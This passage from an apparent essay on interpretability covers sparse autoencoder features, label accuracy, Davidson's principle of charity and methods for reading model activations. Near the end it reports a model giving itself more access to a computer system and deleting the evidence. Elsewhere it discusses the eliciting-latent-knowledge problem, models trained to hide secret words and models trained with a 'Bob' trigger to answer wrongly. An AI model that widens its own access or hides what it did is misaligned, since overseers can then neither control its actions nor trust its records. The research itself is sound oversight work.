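Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. The runs might disagree because each finds a different sample from a large stock of genuine features, or because they divide up the same activations in different, equally arbitrary ways.

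### Larger dictionaries

The researcher also has to choose how many entries a dictionary will have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some size would give a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken down further.

In "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis", researchers moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding an entry made the rebuilt activations more accurate, the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary with 768 entries had nothing like it. Other additions made the rebuilt activations less accurate, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information and the sparse autoencoder then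 counted it twice.

Larger dictionaries merge features as well as filling gaps, and the merging is not compatible with a canonical set. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along separate directions. A small dictionary can cover them with six entries, one for each colour and shape. A blue square then has a strength of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, at a penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination. Its "blue square" entry points halfway between *blue* and *square* and rebuilds the same activation with a single strength of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. The lower penalty pushes the SAE towards learning "blue square" even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

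To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. When they gave another language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the entry from five candidates, it was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so an Einstein entry may contain much that the listed parts leave out. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

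Sparsity can also cause a feature to stay inactive on some inputs it should cover. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A probe for the first letter may still detect the S, but someone who relied on the feature would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent it.

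### What comes back in every run

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the disagreement between runs in much more detail. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry in one dictionary had a close match in about 75% of the others. This is much higher than the 30% for Llama, but the model was different, the dictionary was smaller, and a match required only the directions used for rebuilding to be similar.

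About half of the entries reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% reappeared in almost none. Removing stable entries damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Training on up to 10 billion words and word fragments reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

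The unstable entries rarely came back individually, but as a group they lay in much the same subspace of activation space each time. A plane, for example, is a subspace of three-dimensional space. The effective size of this subspace was roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable entries.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was more consistent across runs than chance would explain. This resembles the case of the evenly spread activations, where nothing in the loss favours one pair of axes.

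These results suggest that unstable features are not just noise. Features from two runs can cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently, so a researcher may be able to rely on the region even when she cannot rely on a single direction. She can also keep the directions that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from the most stable ones. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

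But we still don't know which division of an unstable region GPT-2 uses, if it uses any. The artificial data had a correct division because the experimenters had put 20 particular features in the plane. The SAEs missed these features because of underdetermination, and a further analysis partly recovered them. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other causes may explain some of the instability.

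Stability does not show that a feature is a unit of the model either. All 96 SAEs had the same size and the same preference for sparsity, so they could all have learned "blue square" because of those shared settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that recurrence across runs does not confirm what a feature means.

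### Good scores for labels

Whether a feature recurs across runs does not determine whether its label is accurate, so labels need separate tests. Usually, a language model acting as judge uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of similar size and trained SAEs on the result. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models. The scores fell to around chance only in a control where the same word produced a new random vector each time it appeared.

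The control suggests why the random networks did so well. Normally a word enters the network as the same vector every time, and random weights preserve much of that consistency. An SAE can then find a feature for, say, the word "whisky", and a judge can easily predict when it will be active. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks usually responded to one word or a few, even in late layers. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract representations.

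Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. A label for "whisky" in a random network may accurately describe when the feature is active, but its score is not evidence that the network learned anything about whisky. Retraining the SAEs and checking whether the same features reappear is more informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this on a random version of GPT-2, few features reappeared reliably, although their labels could still score well.

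### One label for many features

A label can also be accurate and still fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two language models. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times, though the researchers' notes recorded differences between these features, with one active in algebra, for instance, and another in scientific writing. On average, knowing a feature's label narrowed the 722 candidates to the equivalent of about seven.

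A label can still be accurate when several features share it. Many of the features with the same label were in different layers, and a network that needs to match verbs to plural subjects has to carry that information through several layers. But it is misleading to report that a model uses "the plural noun feature", as if there were only one. Ordinary scores do not reveal this problem, because the judge never has to tell similar features apart. McCann proposes a test in which the judge sees one passage that activates only the labelled feature and another that activates only a similar one. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will do no better than chance.

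Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for mislabelled features in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", apparently because both begin with "coff". Steering supported this reading. Given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature turned down it used words like "casket". If the feature had represented coffee, turning it down should not have affected a sentence about a funeral.

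Another feature, supposedly for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". It seems to have responded to whatever followed phrases like "cup of" or "drank". A feature labelled as mentions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all words and word fragments.

Five features in the same layer as the drinks feature had labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the feature about café culture. After they adjusted for differences in the features' overall strength, the feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists, one of which was café culture. On the terms for coffee's cultural significance, three of the other four features responded more strongly than the one with that label.

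Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand from one model, so the examples do not show how often labels are wrong. They also found labels that worked well. One of the five coffee features was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and turning it down stopped the model from mentioning coffee when describing a Swedish breakfast. These results are much better evidence for a concept than a list of passages containing the word "coffee".

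Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise rate a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is passages that activate the feature. They consider the support stronger if attempts to find counterexamples fail and the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Someone has to look for counterexamples such as "coffin" on purpose, because in a random sample of text "coff" is usually the start of "coffee".

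### A vocabulary or a network of relations

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues against the "feature composition view", the idea that if SAEs did find a model's basic units, we might be able to explain all its other meanings in terms of them. For example, the model might represent "king" by combining features for being male, royal and a leader. It might represent a toy lion by taking its representation of a lion, removing *dangerous* and adding *cuddly*.

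Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can rebuild a model's activations by adding up features, but Grindrod thinks this does little to prove that the features are the model's own concepts. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips. Some strips will be identical, so we can build many different words from the same strips. But the strips are parts of printed shapes, and we can learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

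SAE features are promising because many of them are interpretable, so Grindrod examines which ones are active on a particular word. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim around the mouth, four features contributed noticeably to one small model's activation at "growing". They responded to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that often come before "me" or "myself", and verbs involving parts of the body. The last three carry some information about grammar and context, but nearly all of the word's meaning comes from the "grow" feature, which has not been broken down into anything simpler.

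Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually tidy. A random sample of features from a larger model included references to air conditioning systems and technical terms for video compression, which are unlikely to be components of other meanings. Some SAEs have 34 million features, far more than there are words in a model's vocabulary, so they don't have to find a small set of basic features. Fodor also raised an older problem. If the meaning of "red" consists of *coloured* and something else, we should be able to say what that something else means on its own, and nobody seems able to.

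Grindrod prefers holism, the view that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. In a language model, the relevant relation is closeness between vectors, since words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Two models could give "king" the same meaning even if their vector spaces had different numbers of dimensions, provided it had the same neighbours in both, such as "queen" and "prince". Features would then belong to the same network of relations as words, and would be no more basic than words.

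This view fits well with the disagreement between SAEs, because two dictionaries could pick out different points in the same network, and neither would have to contain the true list. But Grindrod thinks holism requires the features to be countable. There is always another direction between any two, so if every direction were a meaningful feature, the network would have infinitely many members. He replies that we should not expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*.

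That seems right about salt but may not be right everywhere. Where SAEs disagree, we cannot yet count the features. It is also unclear why holism should need a count, because we can measure the distance between any two points in a continuous space without listing them first. A more serious difficulty is that relations alone may not determine what a state represents, as the experiment with GPT-3 and rotated grids suggested.

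The evidence counts strongly against treating an SAE dictionary as a model's basic vocabulary. The entries change with the dictionary's size, some combine simpler features, and others leave out cases they ought to cover. The evidence for holism is much weaker. Basic units might exist that SAEs are bad at finding, and none of these experiments changed a feature's neighbours to see whether its own role changed.

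### Real units or useful tools

Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to present them as one valid approximation among several. This is good advice about a whole dictionary, but some individual features justify a stronger claim. If a direction recurs in nearly every run and removing it makes the model's predictions worse, it reflects something about the model, even if the SAE has drawn the feature's boundaries in the wrong place.

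Researchers could also try to build models whose features are easier to identify. Barez and colleagues describe work in which developers train a language model further, together with an SAE, while keeping the SAE's feature directions nearly perpendicular to one another. Each activation then has a unique description in terms of the features. If the model actually comes to use those features, they will have become its own, even though the method imposed them. However, we could not learn from this which features the original model used.

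For an existing model, Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone is enough to produce the concept, and whether the feature affects anything else. The coffee feature partly passes these checks. But four other features in its layer also responded to coffee, so the concept could belong to the group rather than to any one of them. Someone can say that the model represents coffee without knowing which is true, but they need to know before saying that they removed the concept by switching off one feature.

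## Does interpretive charity read human assumptions into a model?

A researcher who labels a feature "coffee" has already assumed that the model categorizes things roughly as she does and that coffee is one of its categories. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that interpreters can't avoid such assumptions, because nobody can begin to understand a speaker without supposing that the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right. This is called the principle of charity. It works well between people, but a researcher who applies it to a language model may find human concepts there only because she assumed them.

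### Why charity seems unavoidable

Two friends are watching boats when a ketch sails past, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the shorter one stands. The speaker may have misjudged the position of the shorter mast, or he may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson thinks the second explanation is more plausible if the speaker's eyesight is good and his view is clear.

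Which sentences a person accepts depends both on what the sentences mean and on what the person believes. An interpreter who starts out knowing neither can't work out either one from acceptance alone. Davidson's solution is to hold belief fixed by provisionally assuming that the speaker believes what the interpreter takes to be true. She then observes when he accepts each sentence and treats those circumstances as the ones that make it true. Later she can attribute a mistake to him where that is easier to explain than an odd meaning. But she can't identify mistakes until she has matched most of his sentences with the world, so she needs a large background of agreement first.

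The same problem comes up inside a network. Suppose a state in a language model is active on nearly all the true statements in a test set and on few of the false ones. It is also active on "Bulls hate the colour red", which is false but widely believed. The model is wrong about bulls if the state means *true*, but has made no mistake if it means *commonly believed*. Suppose that, when prompted, the model outputs that bulls react to the movement of the cape. That favours the reading *commonly believed*, much as good eyesight favours the second explanation of the remark about the yawl.

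The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into two principles. Coherence requires the interpreter to assume that the speaker reasons more or less logically, since without enough consistency there would be nothing to interpret. Correspondence requires her to assume that he believes what she would believe in his position, especially about things they can both see. The article calls Davidson's talk of maximising agreement misleading, because an interpreter should attribute a false belief to a speaker when his history makes that belief more reasonable. Davidson accepted that, even with both principles, several interpretations might be equally good.

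### More exact versions

Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" lists six principles that an interpretation of a person should satisfy as well as it can. Lewis wrote them for human beings, and each has a weak point when applied to a language model.

| Principle | What it requires for Karl | A difficulty with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and wants what we would have believed and wanted in his place | A model may learn from evidence differently |
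| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour | Some outputs may be habits that serve no goal |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to say what is true, and expect this of each other | Models also learn from fiction, advertising and lies |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules | The simplest rules for a network's states may not use our categories |
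| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes | This fails if he has a reason for deception or secrecy |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours | Our language may have no equivalent sentence |

Unlike simple agreement, Lewis's version of charity allows for mistakes that we would have made with the same evidence. If a model's training text ends before an election and it names the previous president, we should not conclude that it means something unusual by "president". Lewis suggested that a common method of learning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from the evidence of Karl, the person being interpreted, to his. It is harder to assume that a network shares our method. The image classifiers that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide learned something different from what people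 would have learned from the same photographs.

The exception for deception creates a circle, because an interpreter can't tell whether Karl has a reason to lie without knowing some of his beliefs and desires. In Lewis's reconstruction of Davidson's approach, the interpreter guesses them, interprets Karl's words, revises the guess, and repeats until the answer stops changing. Lewis preferred to work out the beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and all the evidence he has received, treating his speech as just more behaviour, and only then to interpret his words. That order helps little with a chatbot, whose behaviour is almost all text, but it is more promising with an agent that edits files and runs programs.

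Richard Grandy proposed another refinement in 1973, the principle of humanity. According to philosophy notes from Lander University, charity maximises truth, while humanity maximises intelligibility. Suppose a model has read thousands of forum posts praising a useless pill. Under a crude rule of maximising truth, we would be inclined to read its "cures" as "is said to cure", so that "The pill cures colds" comes out true. Under the principle of humanity, we can give "cures" its usual meaning and accept that the model is wrong, as a person who had read only those posts might be. But this assumes that the model forms beliefs as people do.

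Daniel Dennett's intentional stance turns similar assumptions into a method of prediction. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes Dennett's instructions, which are to treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. This works for a chess program, but also for a robot vacuum cleaner, and DeVita objects that saying the vacuum wants a clean flat does not describe what is really happening. He would describe an AI system with a neutral diagram that links a query to stored information and then to an output, with a number for certainty where needed. This avoids the word "belief", but someone still has to decide what the query, the information and the output are about.

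### Where researchers assume agreement

Interpretability researchers rarely mention charity, but they rely on it whenever they choose data. To train a probe for truth, someone has to label statements as true or false, and the labels record what that person believes. The probe may therefore learn to detect what is commonly believed instead of what is true. Researchers can test for this with common misconceptions and with statements that the original labellers got wrong and somebody later corrected. If the probe keeps reproducing the labellers' mistakes when the model's other behaviour shows that the model has the right answer, "truth" is probably the wrong name for what the probe detects.

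A researcher can also find a direction by writing pairs of prompts, averaging the activations for each side, and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose she wants a direction for confidence and compares "You are a confident expert" with "You are an unsure beginner". In a toy model where one number tracks confidence and another tracks expertise, the difference might be (3, 2), which is (0.83, 0.55) when scaled to length 1. Adding 2 units of expertise and no confidence then raises the score along this direction by 1.1, so an unsure expert would look somewhat confident. She can find the error by writing pairs that change expertise but not confidence, but she will only do this if she has noticed that the two are different. A pair of opposites that seems natural to her may combine several things that the model represents separately.

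The preference for readable features has a similar effect. If researchers study the features they can label and ignore the rest, the model will seem to use familiar concepts. They could check this by running the model with only the labelled features. If it performs much worse, the unlabelled part matters, although some of it may be familiar concepts that the method has split up badly.

Language models now write and grade many of the labels. Because they learned from human text, they are likely to suggest the same sorts of concepts a person would. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examined tests in which a language model, acting as judge, reads an explanation of another model's behaviour and predicts that model's classifications. When the task was easy, adding the explanation often made no difference, apparently because the judge could already guess the answer. Explanations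 helped most with categories that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Experimenters can guard against this problem by comparing scores with and without the explanation, or by replacing category names with meaningless codes so that the judge has to use the explanation.

When researchers steer a model and read what it writes, they usually take the words at face value. Davidson gives a reason for caution when he imagines being a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about bodily processes instead of emotions and thoughts. Someone might adopt the new phrases but use them exactly as he used the old ones, so his vocabulary would not show whether his concepts had changed. If a researcher amplifies a feature she thinks represents risk and the model starts calling everything "risky", she can check whether it also chooses safer bets, buys more insurance in a simulation,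 and draws the usual conclusions from equivalent words in other languages. If the model only uses the word more often, she has found a feature for the word rather than the concept.

### Two translators with the same score

In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a particularly difficult case, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there. People can see the vault only through a camera. They want to train a second component, a translator, to read the system's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they think they know the answer.

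*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two translators that this might produce: a direct translator, which reports what the model internally represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | a diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
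| A thief took it openly | an empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | a diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both translators get a perfect score. Adding the third kind makes things worse if nobody spots the trick, because people will label it "yes" and training will reward the human simulator. More careful labelling helps only with tricks that people can detect. Preferring the simpler translator might not help, because a direct translator could be very complicated if the system's internal states differ greatly from our concepts.

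This is a case of underdetermination if the system represents where the diamond is. The translators give different answers about the diamond's location, which someone could check by opening the vault. Charity contributes to the problem because the people training the translator assume that their own judgments about the examples match what the system represents. That assumption is usually right, but the few exceptions are the cases they built the translator to handle.

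*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on language models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". Probes trained on the activations from Alice's prompts were then applied to Bob's, where they continued to track the right answers even though the models' outputs were wrong. Probes trained only on Alice's easy questions did slightly worse but still recovered much of the truth on Bob's hard ones. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiments on recurrent neural networks, and describes the main difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge as finding patterns that generalise to questions we can't check.

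These results are encouraging because they show that a model can keep a representation of the right answer that does not depend on what it is about to write. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) also found that a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as one given college problems, which suggests that people may not need to label the hardest cases. But the experiments with Bob mainly ruled out that the probes were reading what the model would write. The probes could still be reading what a well-informed person would believe, because the experimenters themselves knew the right answers. Distinguishing that from a representation of the right answer would require testing questions on which well-informed people are confidently wrong and the model is right.

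Probes that need no labels have the same difficulty. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found truth-related directions by pairing the "yes" and "no" answers to each question and looking for a direction along which the two had opposite values. A direction that represents truth would meet this condition, but so would one that represents what most people would say, whenever most people have an opinion.

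*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses a different method, which tells the model during training how reliable the current evaluator is. The evaluators range from poor to good, and in deployment the method tells the model to answer as if for an ideal one. This is meant to teach the model to use its own knowledge as the evaluators improve. However, none of the evaluators in training is ideal, so the model could instead learn to answer as the best of them would. Both policies fit the training data, but they give different answers wherever the best evaluator would make a mistake.

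### Training a model to describe activations

A more ambitious kind of translator answers open questions in English. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the task in 2024 under the name LatentQA, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do it more generally. An activation oracle receives another model's activations along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The prompt contains placeholder characters, and after the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation to the oracle's own activation at a placeholder:

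new activation = h + ‖h‖ × (v / ‖v‖)

Here v is the activation under study, h is the oracle's own activation, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), the method rescales v to (0, 5) to match the length of h, then adds it to h to get (3, 9).

The training data contained about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions given to the other model. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on models with secrets, including 20 that played the word game Taboo, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of the four kinds of task tested, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including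 methods that used only the models' text.

Secret words help rule out what *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls text inversion. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and then answer as any reader would. Such an oracle would be close to a human simulator. It would do well on "What is the assistant's tone?", but we would learn nothing about the model that we couldn't learn by reading the conversation. In the Taboo experiment, the text does not contain the secret word, although a clever reader could still guess it if the hints were good enough.

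Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. Improving the training data and other parts of the method raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Asking the same question several times also helped. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers that at least eight out of ten samples agreed on raised this to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Checking for agreement can filter out random guesses, but it would not filter out an assumption that the oracle makes every time.

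The method of scoring answers can also mislead experimenters. One oracle was 50% accurate at detecting whether a model was flattering its user, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But it was less confident in that "No" when flattery was present, and given one example with flattery and one without, it could rank them correctly 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues found that on some narrower tasks, extra training never made oracles reliably better than a simple linear probe.

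All these oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement for most of the training. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The reconstructor reads only the English and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for success, measured as

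fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean. The models in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this goal doesn't require the English to be readable, or to have anything to do with what the activation represents. Suppose the verbaliser writes "dog" for every activation about cats and "cat" for every activation about dogs. The reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap, and the pair will score perfectly with false descriptions. This is the same problem as the shuffled reading of the dog, the cat and the parrot, except that here the networks do the shuffling. To keep the descriptions sensible, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the source text,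 which brought in human assumptions. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how much an autoencoder's starting point matters. It describes two autoencoders trained on the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's honest guesses about what the model might be thinking, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final reconstruction scores were similar, at 0.70 and 0.68. But when a language model checked the claims in their descriptions against the source text, it judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The first autoencoder's figure had been 21% before it was trained to reconstruct activations, so that training made its descriptions less plausible.

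The two sets of descriptions differed greatly but scored almost the same, much like Quine's rival manuals, though much of the score may come from what both got right. Even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of the guesses, which concerns those words, reached 0.67. Training also removed some irrelevant assumptions. When the experimenters added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and carried no information about the activation.

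The descriptions from Anthropic's larger autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were much better. According to the same source, 64% of claims about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. The autoencoder's reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of the small models, so a higher score does not mean more accurate descriptions. The general reason, given by Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

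Editing a description is a better test. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to fit the edit, most often ending with "mouse" or "house". If the autoencoder had swapped the meanings of animal words, writing "mouse" should have pushed the model towards some other animal. The result is good evidence that these words had roughly their usual meanings in the description. It is weaker evidence about what kind of state the model was in, such as whether it was planning a rhyme or just associating words.

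Researchers have since proposed several other checks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, so that one accurate sentence can't make up for several false ones. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) replaces the activation with a different one and checks whether the ranking of candidate concepts changes, as it should if the method depends on the activation. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained descriptions to distinguish between ranges of possible activations instead of predicting a single one. This kept the benefits of the usual training while limiting the growth of invented claims. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a Taboo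 model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. Subtracting the original's activations removes much of the information about the text that the two share, which makes it harder to succeed by text inversion.

Claims about a model's motives are the hardest to check. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an episode in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone can confirm the removal from the records, but the description also attributes a motive, one that a person would probably have had and that Lewis's rationalisation principle would also suggest. A model could instead clean up because its training rewarded tidy work. Researchers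 could test this by repeating the episode with files that no one would find suspicious and checking whether the model still removed them and whether the description still mentioned detection.

### Could a model's concepts be untranslatable?

Davidson thought it made no sense to suppose that someone had a wholly alien set of concepts. He identified a conceptual scheme, a way of dividing up the world, with a language or a group of languages that translate into each other. An alien scheme would then belong to a language we couldn't translate at all, but we would need some reason to call it a language. One reason could be that it organises the world, as we organise a closet. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and if the aliens are arranging the same things as we are, we can begin to translate. Another reason could be that its sentences fit all possible experience, but Davidson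 argued that this only means the sentences are true.

So an alien scheme would be a set of sentences that are mostly true but that we cannot translate. To see whether this is possible, Davidson turned to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence into English. Davidson concluded that we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. If he was right, we cannot make sense of the description "mostly true but untranslatable".

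Davidson accepted that translation can partly fail, since we can notice that one word has no equivalent if we understand most of the words around it. He thought we have no general principle for deciding whether such a gap is a difference in concepts or in beliefs. He also refused to conclude that everyone shares the same conceptual scheme, because that claim makes sense only if it makes sense to say that schemes differ.

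There is also a positive argument for expecting agreement. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that on his view, the usual causes of a belief help to determine what it is about. An interpreter sees a rabbit, notices the speaker responding to the same rabbit, and connects the speaker's words with it. Language models have a weaker causal connection to the world, through the text they learned from, and this justifies some charity. A system probably could not learn to predict so much human text without tracking many of the distinctions its writers made. But a text-only model shares only part of that causal chain with us, and it could track a distinction without having our concept of it.

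Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think AI systems could have contents that we lack. They imagine that life expectancy is falling in some community and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and other data, and identifies the crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent weather system. It may have found a connection between these cases that fits none of our categories, such as disease or violence. Here we at least know that the system is sorting things into a category. A system that made maps and kept redesigning its own methods might end up using no names or categories at all.

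Davidson's method might not produce a translation for two reasons. First, we could recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matched its categories. Second, the method requires beliefs, desires or rational action, and an AI system might have none. Davidson could reply that the first problem is a small failure of translation, which he allowed. But even one untranslated category could mislead someone checking a model for dangerous plans, if those plans involved it. The second problem seems more serious for an activation than for a whole model, because Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, and an activation is not a sentence that anyone accepts or rejects. For whole models, the problem is less serious than it was, since some now act as agents and their actions give an interpreter more to explain.

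Cappelen and Dever also ask what gives a system's words their meaning, a question philosophers call metasemantics. Human words may get their meaning from our intentions, our conventions or the words' causal history, but Cappelen and Dever argue that this could have been otherwise. For example, "Aristotle" refers to a particular man partly because we care about the history of the name, and names might work differently for people who ignored such history. So when a model writes "Lucie is high risk", the English words alone do not guarantee that its output means that Lucie is high risk. The meaning might come from ordinary English conventions, or from something peculiar to the model, such as the way Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, collected and stored the model's training text.

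Not every such proposal deserves to be taken seriously. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, and that for rocks, meaning depends on the position of quartz crystals. This person has not explained how the crystals could give the rock's "statement" conditions under which it would be true. The suggestion about Common Crawl seems to have the same problem, since nobody has explained how a method of storing web pages would make a sentence about snow true or false. The appeal to English conventions is stronger, at least for the text that a model writes, because the model's readers and developers use that text as English. The appeal does not extend to activations, because no community uses them to communicate.

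Even if a model has alien contents, Cappelen and Dever think we could deal with them in two ways. The first is to use a concept of ours that plays a similar role. They compare this to one person saying "ouch" and another saying "I am in pain". On one view of language, the first expresses pain and the second reports it, so the remarks differ in content, but each speaker can treat the other's remark as the nearest equivalent. The second way is to acquire the content ourselves. We could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes. But if "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the light flash", we have learned nothing about the category. To give the word the same content as the system's signal, we would need to know what gives the signal its meaning.

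Cappelen and Dever take a moderate view of present systems, calling them "fundamentally different, but not alien". People build these systems to tell ducks from other things and malignant tumours from benign ones, so the systems' abilities overlap with ours. This view seems about right, and it gives researchers a reason to try familiar concepts first. But it doesn't make a familiar translation good evidence that the model shares the concept, because most current methods can't return any other kind of answer. For example, an oracle will answer in English even when asked about a state that has no English equivalent.

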